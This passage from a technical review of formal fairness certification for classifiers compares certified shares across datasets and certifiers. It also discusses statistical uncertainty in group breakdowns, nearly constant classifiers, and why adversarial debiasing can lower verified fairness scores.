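| Adult, race | 50 | 76.2% | 65.3% | 53.5% |
| Adult, gender | 50 | 76.2% | 52.5% | 43.6% |

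On Adult, letting gender change lowers the certified fraction by 23.7 percentage points, while letting race change lowers it by 10.9. On COMPAS, the two reductions are about the same. Part of such a difference may come from how the developer scaled each column.

When both attributes may change, along with the numerical features, the certified share is 35.6% on Adult and 54.4% on COMPAS. As expected, both shares are lower than when only one attribute may change, because the set of similar individuals is larger.

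Wrong labels alone account for much of the loss on some datasets. On German Credit, 52% of inputs fail before anyone's gender changes, and the two further requirements remove only another five percentage points. The final 43.0% is therefore poor evidence that the classifier depends on gender. So many inputs may fail at first partly because ten wrong labels are 1% of German Credit but only about 0.1% of COMPAS, where 95% pass. The proportion of wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because a single wrong label among Student's 649 records, about 0.15%, lowers the share that passes to 60%.

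### Precision and time limits

Some of the largest differences in certified shares come from the choice of certifier. Kim and colleagues ran Fairify and FairQuant on the same five German Credit networks, with age as the protected attribute and ε = 0. Fairify's partitions are equal in size, so the share of them it certifies is also a lower bound on the fair volume.

| Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant |
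|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.67% | 0% | 32.67% |
| 100 | 74.67% | 0% | 42.21% |
| 9 | 75.33% | 2.98% | 58.44% |
| 10 | 70.67% | 99.00% | 99.65% |
| 124 | 69.33% | 0% | 99.80% |

For the network with 124 neurons, Fairify reached its 30-minute limit without proving anything, while FairQuant certified 99.80% of the input space in 1.24 seconds. Among the five networks, this one ranks joint last by Fairify's results and first by FairQuant's.

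Time limits make the results depend on the computer and partly on chance. Fairify checks the partitions in random order until time runs out, so two runs on the same network can give slightly different results. FairNNV marks the people it has not finished checking as unknown, which lowers its score. FairQuant finished every network within its time limit, but its rule for when to stop cutting the input space has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues expect its certified shares to rise if the user allows more cuts.

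To compare two models, a developer should use the same certifier with the same limits and report unknown cases separately from violations. Even then, one model may have a higher certified fraction only because it is easier to verify. Ranzato and colleagues avoid this problem for single decision trees because their verifier is exact for them, so a higher certified fraction always means that the tree treats more of the test set fairly.

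### Differences between groups

Li and colleagues also compared the certified shares of demographic groups, with race and gender both free to change and numerical features free to vary slightly. They don't state how many inputs they tested, but every percentage in the table above for Adult, COMPAS and Default Credit corresponds to a whole number of people out of 101. For example, 43.6% is 44 of 101. A sample of 101 also fits the Adult groups:

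| Group | Adult | Counts that fit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 35.3% | 24 of 68 | 61.9% |
| White women | 33.3% | 8 of 24 | 100% |
| Other men | 33.3% | 2 of 6 | 52.2% |
| Other women | 66.7% | 2 of 3 | 60.0% |
| Everyone | 35.6% | 36 of 101 | 54.4% |

These counts are a reconstruction. They reproduce every percentage in the Adult table except the average for white people, which comes to 34.8% instead of the paper's 34.7%. Multiples of the counts would fit equally well.

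If the counts are right, the highest share on Adult comes from a group of only three people, two of whom were certified. If everyone had the same 35.6% chance of being certified, at least two of three people would be certified about 29% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for two out of three runs from 9% to 99%, so the result is not evidence that the groups differ.

The overall figures are uncertain too. For 44 of 101, the sampling error is about ten percentage points either way, so the range is 34% to 53%. The differences between columns in the earlier table are more reliable if Li and colleagues tested the same people each time. On Adult, nine people passed when only gender could change but failed when the numerical features could vary too, and sampling error can't reverse the direction of that difference.

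The COMPAS groups are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues' text gives women of other races the lowest share, 52.2%, but their table lists that figure for men of other races and 60.0% for the women. No set of group sizes could produce all the averages in the table, so at least one of them must be wrong. The average for white people is only slightly above the figure for white men, which implies about 20 white men for each white woman. The 100% for white women may therefore be based on a single person.

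Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why groups might differ. One is historical bias in the data. The other is that a small group has few training points nearby, so its members' nearest neighbours are spread over a larger area and a small change in the input replaces fewer of them.

Sparse training data can raise the certified share by leaving fewer possible neighbours. Suppose there is one feature, K is 3, ε is 0.1 and all training points lie on the same side of the applicant. If they are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the certifier finds only three possible neighbours, because the third is at most 3.1 away and the fourth is at least 3.9 away. If the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, it finds five, because the third is at most 0.4 away and the fifth can come equally close. The extra candidates give a rival label more chances to win. With sparse data, however, the prediction relies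 on training cases that are less like the applicant.

But when race and gender are free to change, density within a racial group can't by itself explain why certified shares differ between groups. Two people who differ only in these attributes, such as a white man and a black woman with the same job, age and education, have the same set of similar individuals, so the classifier is either fair to both or unfair to both. Any real difference in the share of each group that is treated fairly must come from the other features, for example because one group has more members close to the decision boundary. A certified share broken down by group therefore doesn't measure how much the model discriminates against that group.

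### High scores from nearly constant classifiers

A constant classifier is 100% fair and has 75.4% accuracy on Adult, so high fairness and respectable accuracy don't prove that a model is useful. Ranzato and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which is low for such classifiers.

Their fair tree for German Credit, which is fair to 99.5% of the test set, gives almost everyone the same label. It has two leaves, so it tests only one condition for each customer. Its accuracy is 72.00%, only two more correct predictions among 200 people than always predicting the most common label. If its balanced accuracy of 52.54% describes the same tree, it correctly classifies only about four of the 58 people with the less common label.

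Kim and colleagues' German Credit networks show the same pattern. The two with certified shares above 99% have accuracies of 70.67% and 69.33%, about what a network would get by classifying everyone as a good credit risk. The three more accurate networks have certified shares between 33% and 58%. The first two networks' results would make sense if they gave nearly everyone the same prediction, but this isn't certain because Kim and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy.

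A high certified share doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Of the 12 Adult networks in the same experiments, the most accurate, at 85.24%, had the second-highest certified share, 90.68%. On Crime, the fair tree of Ranzato and colleagues is fair to 75.19% of the test set, while an ordinary tree is fair to 24.31%. The fair tree is also slightly more accurate, at 79.45% against 77.69%. The two labels are equally common in Crime, so a constant classifier would be right only about half the time, and the fair tree's higher share can't come from predicting the same label for nearly everyone.

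### Debiasing can lower the certified share

Attempts to make a model fairer can lower the certified fraction. Tumlin and colleagues found this with adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the protected attribute, in this case gender, from the classifier's output. Training penalises the classifier whenever the adversary succeeds, so the classifier learns to reveal less about a person's gender.

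They applied this to their three Adult networks. Accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, and all three group fairness measures improved for every network. Disparate impact, the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group, improved by 0.049 to 0.148. The gap between the groups in how often the network correctly classifies people with high incomes shrank by 0.048 to 0.144. Yet the debiased networks generally had lower Verified Fairness scores than the originals for ε between 0.02 and 0.10.

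Tumlin and colleagues hypothesize that debiasing works on the training data but fails in parts of the input space with few training examples, which verification also covers. This does not easily explain the result, because apart from the change of gender, the sets of similar inputs they checked were small regions around records from the dataset.

The two kinds of fairness may also conflict. If men in the bank's data have higher incomes on average, a model can bring the approval rates closer together by lowering every man's score a little. This makes an applicant's sex harder for the adversary to predict from the output. But sex now affects the score directly, so a man and a woman with identical finances can get different decisions. Debiasing may also move more people close to the decision boundary, where small changes in age or working hours can reverse a prediction.

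A comparison at ε = 0, where only gender changes, could help separate these explanations. If the debiased networks' outputs changed more often than those of the originals, the networks would have become more dependent on gender. Otherwise, the lower scores would have to come from smaller margins. Tumlin and colleagues report the comparison only for positive ε, where either effect would lower the score.
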